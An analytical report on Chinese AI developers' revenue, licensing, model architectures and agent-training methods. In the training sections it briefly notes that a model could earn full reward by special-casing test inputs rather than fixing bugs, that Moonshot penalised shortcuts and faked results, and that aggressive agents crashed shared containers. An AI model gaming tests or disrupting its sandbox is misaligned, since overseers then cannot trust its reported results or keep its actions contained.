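In 2025 Zhipu earned 724 million yuan, 73.7% of it from on-premise deployment (installing models on customers' own machines). In the first half of 2026 it earned 954 million yuan, 86.5% of it from its API and open platform. On-premise revenue fell by a fifth to 129 million yuan. *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*, by Mo and Baptista, puts the half-year total at about $142 million. Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) states that the half-year figures are unaudited.

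Some of the change came from existing customers switching from on-premise installations to the API (贾, 2026, *智谱的增长，下一步看什么？*). Zhipu's board secretary, Xiao Lei, told analysts that the company had not planned the shift and that it resulted from better models. But around the time of its listing, Zhipu had talked of cutting back on-premise work, which is labour-intensive and slow to bring in cash (魏, 2026, *单月收入9亿，够智谱敬自己一杯了*).

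As Zhipu's sales shifted from on-premise projects to its API, other companies hosting its open models became a bigger threat. An on-premise customer pays for a project with a contract, delivery and acceptance tests, and a free download can serve as a sample. An API customer can switch much more easily to another company that hosts the same model.

Zhipu changed its licence soon afterwards. The download page for *GLM-5.3*, the flagship model it announced in August 2026, lists a separate licence instead of the usual MIT one. Cloud platforms that sell model hosting and have revenue above $10 billion now need a security review and a commercial licence to use Zhipu's most advanced model. By mid-September Zhipu had signed revenue-sharing agreements with several Chinese and foreign cloud companies and expected to book the first income from October. It had not disclosed its partners or its percentage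 of the revenue.

钛媒体 argues instead that a company that earns its money from its own API can use the MIT licence because every copy of the model advertises its platform, while a company that depends on outside hosts must restrict them. This explanation fits Zhipu's smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which was released under MIT. It doesn't fit Zhipu's flagship GLM-5.3 or Moonshot, which restricts large hosts even though it gets more than 70% of its revenue from its API. Zhipu and Moonshot both tightened the terms on their flagship models, where they have more bargaining power because large cloud platforms would want to sell those models.

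Zhipu's annualised revenue was $1.6 billion at the end of August and $1.8 billion across all its businesses by mid-September, and management expected $3 billion by the end of the year. The August figure implies about $133 million, or 900 million yuan, for that month alone, nearly as much as Zhipu earned in the whole first half. 周's first-quarter figure of 1.7 billion is in yuan and matches the $250 million Zhipu announced in March. However, Xiao explained that annualised revenue counts orders and differs from the revenue in the accounts. Xiao estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue has been two to four times the revenue in its accounts.

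Customers can also leave. 贾 points out that subscription software companies usually have long contracts, so investors can learn something about the next year from a good month. Zhipu instead booked 89.6% of its first-half revenue at the moment of sale or use. A better model from a competitor could reduce that income quickly.

Zhipu's first half had already disappointed some investors. 魏 reports that revenue was about 30% below a forecast of 1.35 billion yuan and gives three reasons: GLM-5.2 took off only in mid-June, analysts underestimated the price war among model companies, and they expected on-premise sales to hold up. The price war is the least convincing reason, because Zhipu's average API price doubled. A shortage of machines, which forced Zhipu to ration a popular product, seems a better explanation.

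*智谱高管：算力瓶颈缓解，ARR指引上调至30亿美元* (吕, 2026) reports a calculation by Zhipu's management that 30 billion yuan of computing equipment, with 60% of it serving customers, could bring in 40 billion yuan a year. The calculation assumes enough demand to run every machine for customers at full load and full price. The 40 billion yuan is more than three times the annualised revenue Zhipu reported in September, and outside hosts selling the same models for less would make it harder to reach. Zhipu still spends far more than it earns. In the first half it spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and development and lost 2.07 billion.

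### Moonshot's negotiations with cloud companies

Moonshot's annualised revenue passed $100 million in March 2026 and reached $300 million in June, before K3 came out. It reached $200 million in May according to 钛媒体, or in April according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). These numbers come from press reports and are less reliable than Zhipu's accounts. Moonshot has filed confidentially to list in Hong Kong, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*.

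In late August Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to put K3 on their cloud platforms, and it wanted up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services. China Economic Review's *China's Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026) notes that a deal could be the first big one of its kind between a Chinese AI company and a major American cloud provider. The talks were at an early stage, and Reuters cited unnamed people for the details.

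The two sides had not agreed on how to split the money, how to count tokens or who could see customer data, according to 凤凰网's *中国AI新星谈判美国AI巨头，要分30%收入* (2026). A small host sells K3 by the token, so its K3 revenue is easy to add up. But a large cloud provider's customer may sign a contract worth tens of millions of dollars that covers K3 and many other products at a general discount, and the two sides would then have to agree how much of the payment belongs to K3. Moonshot would also need usage records to check its share, but the cloud provider has to keep its customers' data private.

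Politics could also block a deal. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in July that the government might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist. American officials accused the company of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, which Moonshot denies.

Moonshot has had more success with smaller partners. In July the Chinese IT company Chinasoft International disclosed an agreement to share token revenue with Moonshot. The chief executive of the American cloud company DigitalOcean also confirmed a paid agreement, which includes help running the model efficiently and early access to the next one. A host might pay for those benefits even under an MIT licence, so the deal doesn't show that Moonshot's licence restrictions bring in money. 周 concluded in August that the new licences had given developers a reason to negotiate but had not yet produced significant income in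 any company's accounts.

### Alibaba and ByteDance

Alibaba can profit from open models even when other companies make them, because Alibaba Cloud sells computing power and other developers' models, including Kimi K3, as well as its own. According to 未尽研究, Alibaba's AI-related cloud products had annualised revenue of about $7.3 billion in the latest quarter it had reported by August 2026. That was more than three times the estimate for Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot combined, although Alibaba's figure covers more than sales of Qwen.

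A free Qwen model therefore helps Alibaba if it brings developers to its cloud. It helps much less if they run the model on a competitor's cloud, or if a competitor uses it to build a rival to Alibaba's coding product. The Qwen3.8-Max licence restricts large companies in those two businesses but not most other users. Of all the licences, this one most closely matches its developer's sources of income.

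ByteDance has less to gain from opening its best models. A start-up can use free weights to get noticed, but ByteDance already has a mass audience through Doubao. It can see how people use its models in its own app, without waiting for feedback from outside developers. Opening the models would also let rivals such as Tencent put the same technology into their apps, unless the licence prohibited it.

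The app can't be the whole explanation, because Alibaba also has large consumer apps and still released its flagship model's weights in August. ByteDance also has a cloud business that might benefit from more outside developers. It has weaker reasons than a start-up to open its models, but it could still decide to, especially if it wanted to win developers from Alibaba.

### The founders' reasons

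Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, talks about openness mainly in commercial terms. He told reporters that open models would be the "absolute winner" once they matched closed ones in ability, according to 澎湃新闻. He argued that everyone in an open ecosystem can profit from it, and that its total market will end up far larger than the closed one. Even if he is right, Moonshot's share of that market could be small, which may be why its licence requires large hosts to negotiate.

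Moonshot also gave a less commercial reason for releasing K3's weights. It said that a technology with effects as far-reaching as those of artificial general intelligence should grow in a broad, open ecosystem. This reason is harder to test, but Moonshot published some of its training infrastructure along with the weights, which it didn't need to do to sell API access.

Liang gave a different account in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet 暗涌. He described open source as more a cultural choice than a commercial one, and said that keeping a model closed gives only a brief lead when the technology is changing quickly. He also said that a company's lasting value is in its team, and that researchers take pride in seeing others build on their work.

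Open publication can help a company recruit and keep researchers, a benefit that the usual commercial argument leaves out. This motive fits DeepSeek's continued use of the MIT licence better than a desire for hosting income does. But Liang described it when DeepSeek still relied on its hedge fund for money. The company has since taken outside investment, and by the summer of 2026 Liang was reportedly telling investors how many months it would take to recover its costs.

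## Research-led developers: DeepSeek and its rivals

A hedge fund financed DeepSeek for its first three years, so its researchers could work on problems that interested them without first considering whether the results would sell. People call it a research-led lab largely for that reason. The label is harder to check than "open-source", which can be checked against a model's licence, because it concerns a company's motives for doing research.

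### What counts as research-led

A research-led lab starts from research questions, such as how a model could handle very long texts with little compute, and builds products from the answers. Other labs start from what customers want and do whatever research that requires. Both kinds can publish a lot, so a long list of papers is weak evidence that a lab is research-led. Alibaba's Qwen team, for example, won a best-paper award in 2025 at NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, but Alibaba makes its AI money from a cloud business and wrote its flagship model's licence to protect that business.

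A more useful test of whether a company is research-led is what it does when research and products compete for the same people and chips. DeepSeek would no longer fit the label if it moved most of its engineers to apps, dropped research that no forthcoming product needed, or chose which methods to try based on launch dates. Secrecy would count against it less, since a company can do basic research without publishing it. Selling products would not count against it, because research on this scale costs billions and has to be funded somehow.

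### DeepSeek's origin and research record

Liang Wenfeng and fellow graduates of Zhejiang University built High-Flyer in the mid-2010s to trade shares using machine learning. The fund had assembled about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the United States restricted their sale to China in October 2022. Liang launched DeepSeek in 2023 with High-Flyer's money, as Griessel (2026) recounts in *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* DeepSeek therefore began with a large supply of chips and no outside investors asking for growth.

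Liang has described the company's aims in much the same way ever since. In 2023 he told the business outlet 暗涌 that DeepSeek would concentrate on models and not rush into applications. In 2024 he told the same outlet that one of DeepSeek's best-known methods began as a young researcher's idea, and that staff could use the training machines without approval. In July 2026, details leaked from his nearly four-hour meeting with investors. *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (林, 2026) reports that Liang told them DeepSeek was working only on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, and that everything else was a by-product.

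DeepSeek's product range fits this account. The company offers a chatbot and an API and has recently added agent software, but it has no video generator and no equivalent of Alibaba's office assistant. Its chatbot topped app-store charts in January 2025, but the company did little to build on that success. Liang admitted at the meeting that many of the products were unfinished and that DeepSeek had not filled the gaps, and he called this a culture of restraint. He also said the team generally doesn't work overtime, partly because research needs a relaxed environment.

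Much of DeepSeek's published work since 2024 aims to reduce the memory and computation that models need for long texts. Its V2 model introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA), which shrinks the entry the model stores for each token. V3, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, kept the method. In 2025, V3.2 added DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which lets the model use only some of the stored entries. V4, released in 2026, also reduces the number of entries stored.

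DeepSeek trained R1, released in January 2025, using reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems whose answers software could check. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned to write out long chains of reasoning without first being trained on examples written by people. DeepSeek published the method, and other developers soon trained reasoning models in similar ways.

A company focused on product launches would probably have changed research topics more often. But processing long texts more cheaply also lowers the cost of running an API, so the same research record would fit a company that simply wants to reduce its expenses.

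### How DeepSeek V4 handles long texts

Attention is the part of a language model that relates each token to the tokens before it. For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens. The more closely a key matches, the more of that token's value goes into the result.

This takes much more computation as the text grows. In each layer that uses ordinary attention, the thousandth token takes about a thousand comparisons, and the millionth takes about a million. (A layer is one stage of the calculation, and large models have dozens.) Processing a million-token text takes about 500 billion comparisons per layer, and doubling the length quadruples the total. To avoid recomputing the earlier keys and values, the software also keeps them all in memory, in the KV cache. An agent that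 has worked for hours on a large program can fill a lot of expensive memory this way.

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes two ways of reducing the computation that attention requires. Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA) first merges the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry, using weights learned in training. Each entry also draws on the preceding four tokens, which should help with phrases split between groups. A lightweight scoring step, the "lightning indexer", then rates all the earlier entries for relevance to the current token, and the model computes full attention over only the top 1,024.

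Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA) merges 128 tokens into each entry, leaving so few entries that the model can use them all without a selection step. V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, has 61 layers. The first two use HCA, and the rest alternate between CSA and HCA. A CSA layer can pick out a particular passage, such as one function in a large program, while an HCA layer gives a coarse view of the whole text.

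Both methods also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. Recent words usually matter most, and the model can't use a compressed entry until all the tokens in it have arrived. For the millionth token of a text, the report's settings give these figures for one layer, leaving out the 128 recent tokens:

| Type of attention | Entries stored | Entries in the full calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
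| CSA | 250,000 | 1,024 |
| HCA | About 7,800 | About 7,800 |

The indexer still scores all 250,000 CSA entries, so the computation per token still grows with the length of the text, but much more slowly. DeepSeek reduces the computation this step needs by using very low-precision numbers.

V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. At a context length of one million tokens, it needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the KV cache that V3.2 needed, even though it has more active parameters. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% of V3.2's computation and 7% of its cache. V3.2 was already relatively efficient because it used sparse attention. DeepSeek estimates that V4's cache is about 2% of the size required by a more conventional design.

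These are DeepSeek's own estimates for the longest texts, where the design helps most. It helps much less with short chatbot questions. Some of the saving comes from storing numbers less precisely, which alone nearly halves the cache.

V4 also changes how information passes from one layer to the next. In an ordinary model, each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, and passes the total on. This lets information from early layers survive to the end. Hyper-Connections, an earlier method from ByteDance, replaces the single stream with several parallel ones and lets the model learn how to mix them. If X is the streams entering a layer, the streams leaving it are BX + C·F(AX). F is the layer's calculation, A combines the streams into F's input, C spreads F's output across the streams, and B mixes the existing streams.

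DeepSeek found that training with Hyper-Connections often became unstable when it stacked many layers. The instability comes from applying B repeatedly. A mixing step that enlarged the numbers by 10% each time would enlarge them more than 300-fold over 61 layers.

DeepSeek's version, Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections (mHC), requires every entry of B to be zero or positive, and each row and column to add up to one. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones. With two streams holding 10 and 2, for example, a 70–30 mix gives 7.6 and 4.4, and the total is still 12. Repeating the step cannot make the numbers grow without limit, because the product of two such tables is another such table. V4 uses four streams. To get a valid B, the software makes all the entries positive and then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. DeepSeek reports that mHC adds 6.7% to the time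 of a training stage.

Training V4 was still difficult. The error that training is supposed to reduce sometimes jumped suddenly, and restarting from an earlier saved state did not prevent further jumps. DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, which the routing (the choice of which experts process a token) seemed to make worse. It addressed the problem by choosing the experts with a slightly older copy of the model's weights and by capping the extreme values. In the report, DeepSeek admits that it does not fully understand why these remedies work and says it is sharing them so that others can investigate. This openness suggests that DeepSeek does not publish only to advertise its model.

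### Moonshot's architecture research

Moonshot AI also does architecture research, though that alone does not make it a research-led company. In the abstract of its K3 technical report, Moonshot attributes the 2.8-trillion-parameter model's gains partly to two of its own inventions, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals.

Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) reduces the computing resources needed for long texts in a different way from V4. In a KDA layer, the model keeps a table of fixed size instead of a growing list of keys and values. SemiAnalysis (2026) explains how the table is updated in *Kimi K3: The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*. When a new token arrives, the software first fades the table's old contents slightly. It then looks up the table's value for the new token's key, compares it with the token's actual value, and writes in a correction. If the table gives 6, the actual value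 is 10 and the correction has a strength of one half, the same lookup will then give 8.

In symbols, the new table is DS + βk(v − (DS)ᵀk)ᵀ, where S is the old table, D sets the fading, k and v are the new token's key and value, and β is the strength of the correction. The "delta" is v − (DS)ᵀk, the difference between the new token's value and the stored one. Gated DeltaNet, an older method, fades the whole table at one rate, but KDA has a separate rate for each row, so the model can keep some kinds of information for a long time while quickly dropping others.

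A table of fixed size cannot hold a million tokens exactly. Moonshot therefore uses KDA in 69 of K3's 93 layers and DeepSeek's MLA, a form of full attention, in the other 24. It had tested this mix in Kimi Linear, a much smaller model with 48 billion parameters, and found that about three KDA layers to each MLA layer gave the best balance of quality and cost.

The saving is smaller in practice than in theory. A host that wants to reuse text it has already processed needs a copy of the table saved at the right point, and it can't know that point in advance. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, saves a copy every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt. SemiAnalysis points out that memory use therefore still grows with the text.

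Moonshot's Attention Residuals, like DeepSeek's mHC, modify the model's residual stream. In an ordinary residual stream, every layer's output counts equally, so each layer contributes a smaller share of the total as the model gets deeper. *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a weighted sum instead, in which the model learns how much each layer should draw on each earlier layer, and the weights vary with the input. Keeping every layer's output available takes a lot of memory and communication between chips, so a version that needs less of both groups the layers into blocks and weights the blocks.

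Chen and colleagues trained a model with Kimi Linear's design on 1.4 trillion tokens using the new method, and it did better on every task they tested. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes the improvement as small but consistent and puts the overhead at about 4% in training and 2% in use.

Moonshot says K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2. The DeepLearning.AI review *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains scaling efficiency as how much the model improves for a given amount of computing power. The figure reflects the two inventions as well as better training methods and data and a sparser mixture of experts, in which each token uses only 16 of 896 experts. The abstract does not say how much each change contributed.

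Some evidence for KDA comes from a company with no stake in Moonshot's reputation. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA in test models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, far smaller than K3. Prediction error fell slightly, and scores rose by 2 to 6 percentage points in mathematics and by 5 on a broad knowledge test. The company then adopted KDA with the same three-to-one mix of layers.

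Moonshot and DeepSeek also borrow heavily from each other. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on the earlier model, describes an architecture similar to DeepSeek-V3's. Moonshot trained the model with Muon, a method for calculating how to adjust the weights at each step. It had adapted Muon for large models, and DeepSeek followed much of that work when it trained V4.

In November 2026 Moonshot again borrowed from DeepSeek. Raschka reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro keeps all 69 KDA layers but replaces the 24 MLA layers with DeepSeek Sparse Attention. In those layers the model selects up to 2,048 earlier positions for each token, whereas K3 used the whole text. SemiAnalysis had predicted in August that Moonshot would move away from MLA, but expected the change in a future model such as Kimi K4.

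According to Raschka, Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash combines KDA from Moonshot with sparse attention and four-stream mHC from DeepSeek. Adoption by a competitor with capable researchers of its own is stronger evidence for a method than its inventor's benchmark scores. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, presents Moonshot as starting to pose problems for DeepSeek, which is fair as far as research quality goes.

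Moonshot treats its products differently. It launched K3 inside its own apps and announced new features for its desktop program for office work on the same day. Its architecture research also suits those products, since agents need long contexts more than most software does.

Even so, products don't necessarily set Moonshot's agenda. It published Attention Residuals four months before K3 and tested KDA well before that, and it says it puts most of its effort into foundational research. Moonshot is probably best described as a company that does basic research and quickly turns it into products. DeepSeek's papers are not clearly better than Moonshot's, and it has the stronger claim to the research-led label only because it has neglected its products for longer.

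### ByteDance's long-term research

ByteDance depends mostly on its apps, but it has tried to protect basic research. In January 2025 its Seed team set up Seed Edge, a programme for long-term work on AGI, with its own computing power and longer assessment periods than ordinary product teams have. The topics included new ways for models to reason and learn, and the joint design of models and hardware.

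DeepSeek built part of V4 on Seed's Hyper-Connections, which shows that Seed's work can matter well beyond ByteDance. Seed Edge might be research-led, but ByteDance as a whole is not. The company can afford to fund both speculative research and a huge consumer business, so little can be inferred about its priorities from one protected programme, and outsiders don't know what share of its chips Seed Edge receives.

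### DeepSeek with outside investors

In 2026 DeepSeek took outside investment for the first time, raised the price of V4-Pro in August, and began preparing to list in Shanghai in 2027. These changes could mean that DeepSeek has found a new way to pay for the same research, or that it is slowly becoming an ordinary technology company.

One reason to expect DeepSeek to remain research-led is Liang's control of the company. He led the first funding round himself, and Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that he repeatedly told investors he remained committed to AGI. 林 writes that DeepSeek promised potential investors that it would put breakthrough research first, keep releasing open models and not hurry to make money. Those who invested on these terms would have little reason to say they were misled if profits came slowly.

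DeepSeek also has a research reason to want the money. Liang told investors that Chinese developers trail American ones mainly in resources, not talent, and that DeepSeek's models are only as big as its resources allow. In *딥시크, 외부투자로 몸값 740억달러 껑충…2027년 상하이 IPO 정조준*, 송 (2026) cites an August *Wall Street Journal* report that the company was raising more money for research and computing infrastructure. On this view, the higher valuation and planned listing would help DeepSeek pay for chips.

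Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, also takes the leaked remarks as a sign that Liang is pursuing an ultimate goal in AI rather than short-term gains. But the remarks are Liang's own account, given while he was raising money. They are more believable because founders rarely tell investors that they don't want to chase revenue. Still, investors who hope to own part of the first company to build AGI may find that pitch more attractive than a sales forecast.

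The evidence that DeepSeek is changing comes more from what it has done. Liang told investors he wanted a reasonable profit, not the largest possible one, and DeepSeek raised its prices within a month of the leak. The increase may have had another explanation, such as a shortage of machines at busy hours, but it weakens the idea that DeepSeek cares little about revenue.

The roughly 150 engineering jobs that DeepSeek advertised for its agent software are harder to explain away, since the whole company reportedly had only about 160 employees in early 2025. Liang would presumably reply that products are a step towards AGI, as he told investors, and that a lab can learn a good deal about a model's weaknesses by watching it work as an agent. But he also said that this step needed little of the company's attention, which is hard to reconcile with advertising for about 150 engineers.

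A stock-market listing would put DeepSeek under a kind of pressure it has never faced. Zhipu disappointed some investors this year even though its revenue had grown about fivefold. Liang can resist such pressure as long as he keeps control, but employees who own shares will also notice the share price.

DeepSeek still fits the research-led label for now. It published V4's methods in detail in the same year it took outside money, and it still has few products. Its agent hiring is the best reason to doubt that this will last. 林 reports that DeepSeek could file for its listing as early as the end of 2026, and a prospectus would give outsiders their first proper look at its research spending and staff. Those figures may not settle whether it is still research-led, because a company can count engineers who build agent software as research and development staff.

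## Agent developers: Moonshot AI and Zhipu

Moonshot AI and Zhipu built new flagship models around agents more than a year before DeepSeek began hiring heavily for agent software in September 2026. Moonshot subtitled its *Kimi K2* report "Open Agentic Intelligence" in July 2025. A month later, Zhipu listed "agentic" first among the three abilities in the subtitle of *GLM-4.5* (2025).

An agent lab is a developer that puts most of its effort into models or programs that carry out long tasks with tools. The work includes training models to act, building the software around them, and selling finished agents that run on other companies' models, but few companies do all three.

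### Models, harnesses and finished agents

A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a request, such as a command to open a file or search the web, in a fixed format. The software around the model, often called a harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer or reaches a limit on time or tokens.

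The harness also controls which tools the model can use and how much of the history it sees, which can greatly affect its performance. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that Zhipu's next flagship correctly answered 55.3% of BrowseComp, a set of web-research questions with obscure answers, when it could see the full history. With the same weights, the score rose to 62.0% when the harness blanked out all but the last five rounds of tool results. Moonshot's Kimi K3 depends less on how the harness manages history. It scored 91.2% when the harness condensed long histories and 90.4% when it left them alone, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, an engineering newsletter's reading of the K3 report.

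Manus is the best-known Chinese-founded company selling agents built on other companies' models. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, launched the agent in March 2025 to browse the web and write reports for users. Co-founder Ji Yichao said at the time that it ran on Anthropic's Claude and adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen. The company moved to Singapore that summer, and Meta bought it in December for about $2 billion. Beijing then blocked the deal on national security grounds (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). In June, the founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back, Stan (2026) reports in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*. Manus resumed independent operations in August and now calls itself an "independent agent lab", according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s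 $2 Billion Deal* (2026).

A company like Manus can switch models whenever a better one appears. But it has to pay model suppliers for tokens, and any of those suppliers can launch a competing agent. Moonshot and Zhipu train their own models, so companies like Manus are potential customers for them.

### Practice with simulated tools

Web text contains few complete records of someone using an unfamiliar tool, noticing an error and trying again, so Moonshot generated such records for K2.

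Moonshot first collected more than 3,000 real tools from the code-sharing site GitHub, all built to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. It then used language models to generate over 20,000 more, starting from broad fields such as financial trading and robot control and working down to particular applications. Moonshot created thousands of agents by combining different tools with different instructions, and generated tasks for each agent. Each task had a rubric that defined success and described how the agent should use its tools.

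In the trial runs, other language models played the users, each with its own preferences and way of talking. A simulator stood in for the tools and tracked the effects of each action. If an agent cancelled a hotel booking at the third step, the booking would still be gone at the tenth. The simulator also made some requests fail or only partly succeed, as real software does. A judge model checked each run against the rubric, and Moonshot kept only the successful runs as examples for K2 to imitate.

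The method takes few resources and covers many kinds of work, but a simulator can behave differently from real tools, as Moonshot acknowledges in the report. The automatic judge can also accept a bad run. For coding, Moonshot added real computing environments where it could run the code and test it.

### A coding task from bug report to reward

A made-up bug shows how training on real code works. The steps follow Zhipu's account in *GLM-5*. Like Zhipu, Moonshot builds tasks from GitHub reports and tests.

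Zhipu collects many user reports from open-source projects on GitHub, each paired with the fix and new tests that a programmer later submitted. It filters out the poor pairs and sorts the rest into types, such as bug fixes and new features. It also adds any requirements that are needed to pass the tests but missing from the report. For example, a user might report that a calendar library crashes when someone adds a year to 29 February 2028. If the tests require the answer 28 February 2029 but that isn't in the report, an agent that chose 1 March would fail because of a requirement it could not have known.

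Zhipu's software then works out how to install the library and run its tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes cannot damage anything else. It compares the test results before and after the human fix. For example, 3 tests might fail before the fix and pass after it, while 200 pass both times. The 3 tests are then used to check whether an agent has repaired the bug, and the 200 to check whether it has broken anything else.

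The model receives the report and the faulty code, but not the fix. In one attempt, it might search for the function that adds years, write a short script that reproduces the crash, edit the function and run some tests. The attempt earns a reward of 1 if all 203 tests pass at the end, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a task and two succeed. The average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below. Reinforcement learning makes the choices in the two successful attempts more likely and those in the other six less likely. It adjusts the model only for text the model wrote, not for what the tools returned. If all eight attempts had failed, every reward would have equaled the average and the model would have learned nothing. Developers therefore look for tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

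Moonshot's formula for K2 also limits how much the model can change at once. For each attempt, Moonshot trains the model to minimise (r − r̄ − τ log(π/π_old))², where r is the attempt's reward, r̄ is the group's average reward, π and π_old are the probabilities that the new and old versions of the model would produce that attempt, and τ is a positive constant. The expression is zero when log(π/π_old) equals (r − r̄)/τ. If τ were 1, a successful attempt in the example would ideally become about 2.1 times as likely, and a failed one about 0.78 times as likely. A larger τ would make both changes smaller.

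A model could pass the tests and receive the full reward without fixing the underlying fault, for example by adding a special case for the exact dates in the tests.

### Moonshot's sandboxes for K3

Moonshot's system for K2 could run more than 10,000 sandboxes at once. The company created 51,219,741 sandboxes while training and evaluating K3, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. It started them from about 1.5 million images, which are saved starting states with their own files and software. That averages about 34 sandboxes per image, which is plausible when a model attempts the same task many times.

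The sandboxes also had to withstand the agents' actions. Ordinary containers share the core of the host machine's operating system, which aggressive agents sometimes crashed or froze. Moonshot instead used lightweight virtual machines, each with its own operating system, so an agent could mount disks or even start more virtual machines without interfering with other agents' work.

Moonshot and its partner kvcache-ai released AgentENV, software for managing sandboxes in agentic reinforcement learning, under the MIT licence on the same day as K3's weights, according to Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI, kvcache-ai Open Source AgentENV To Scale Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A sandbox can spend about 98% of its time waiting for the model's next request. AgentENV can save a sandbox in 133 milliseconds and restore it in 49, and a paused sandbox uses no processor time or memory. It can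 also copy a finished sandbox so that a judging program can check it without altering the original.

Pausing also helps when attempts vary widely in length. Some finish in minutes, while others fill much of a million-token context window. Once a set fraction of a batch has finished, Moonshot pauses the rest, updates the model and resumes the unfinished attempts in the next round.

Moonshot first used reinforcement learning to produce nine specialist models, one for each combination of three fields (general work, agent tasks and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. It then trained a single model to combine their abilities. This model attempted tasks itself, and the training software compared the probability the model gave each token with the probability the matching specialist gave. The model could therefore be corrected on its own mistakes, which would not happen if it only copied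 the specialists' finished work.

Moonshot also trained K3 in several harnesses, including versions of its own Kimi Code, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which should make the model easier to use outside Moonshot's products. Moonshot expected the model to look for shortcuts and designed the scoring to discourage them. In tasks about speeding up programs for AI chips, for example, K3 lost points for storing earlier inputs or reducing numerical precision. It earned no points for a web project that failed to build or faked the requested result.

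### Where Zhipu's training differs

Zhipu trained GLM-4.5 in a broadly similar way. The company gathered real and simulated tools, used models to write tasks and attempt them, and kept the runs that several judging agents accepted. For reinforcement learning on agent tasks, it concentrated on web search and coding, where software could check the results. A single badly formed tool request ended an attempt with a reward of zero.

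Reinforcement learning on long tasks is slow, so Zhipu alternated it with imitation. When progress levelled off, Zhipu replaced the original training examples with responses from the improved model, trained a new starting model on them, and resumed reinforcement learning with harder tasks.

Before GLM-5 practised any tasks, Zhipu trained it on text from a wider range of software projects, including roughly 10 million pairs of GitHub reports and code changes combined with related files. Zhipu later built more than 10,000 coding environments from thousands of projects in nine programming languages. It left the agent's errors visible in the example runs but did not train the model to reproduce them, so the model could learn to recover from errors without learning to make them.

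Zhipu also made search questions by linking facts from more than two million web pages. It discarded any question that a model without tools answered correctly even once in eight tries, since such a question would not require searching.

Zhipu differs most clearly from Moonshot in how it schedules reinforcement learning. Moonshot runs its models' attempts and the training on those attempts on the same chips, alternating between the two. For GLM-5's agent training, Zhipu used separate chips for each, so the model could continue making new attempts while it learned from earlier ones. This keeps more of the hardware busy, but the model may change several times before a long attempt ends. An update based on what an older version did can then push the current model in the wrong direction.

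To deal with this, Zhipu discarded attempts that had begun with too old a version of the model. In the remaining attempts, it skipped any token whose probability had changed too much since the model wrote it. If the permitted ratio were 0.8 to 1.2, for example, training would ignore a token whose probability had risen from 0.5 to 0.7, a ratio of 1.4. Zhipu also excluded attempts that failed because the sandbox crashed, so that the model was not penalised for those crashes.

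It is hard to tell which company's method is better, because their models also differ in size, design and data. The published totals can't be compared directly because they count different things. Moonshot could run its 10,000 sandboxes for K2 at the same time, Zhipu's 10,000 environments for GLM-5 were separate coding tasks, and the 51 million sandboxes for K3 are a cumulative count that includes evaluation.

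### The products

Moonshot sells agents under its own name. Kimi Code writes and repairs programs, and Kimi Work is a desktop program for office tasks. Moonshot also uses its models in its own engineering. It reports that an early version of K3 did most of the team's late work on optimising kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on AI chips.

Kimi can also split a complex task among several agents that work at the same time, a feature called Agent Swarm that *Kimi K2.5* (2026) introduced. To compare 30 suppliers, for instance, a coordinating agent could assign a subagent to each and combine the findings. Moonshot trained the coordinator to divide the work and kept the subagents' weights fixed. It said at launch that K2.5 could direct up to 100 subagents. Each extra agent uses more tokens, but running them in parallel can save a lot of time on research that splits into independent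 parts. It helps less with a bug like the one in the calendar library, where each step depends on the one before.

Zhipu's main agent product is a subscription, the GLM Coding Plan. Customers can use it in more than 20 coding tools, including Claude Code, OpenCode and Zhipu's own ZCode. *Chinese AI firm opens online store to sell coding subscriptions* (Ma, 2026) reports that the price of the middle tier, Pro, rose from 149 to 538 yuan a month (about $22 to $79). Since September the company has also sold the plan through a shop on Tmall, Alibaba's consumer marketplace.

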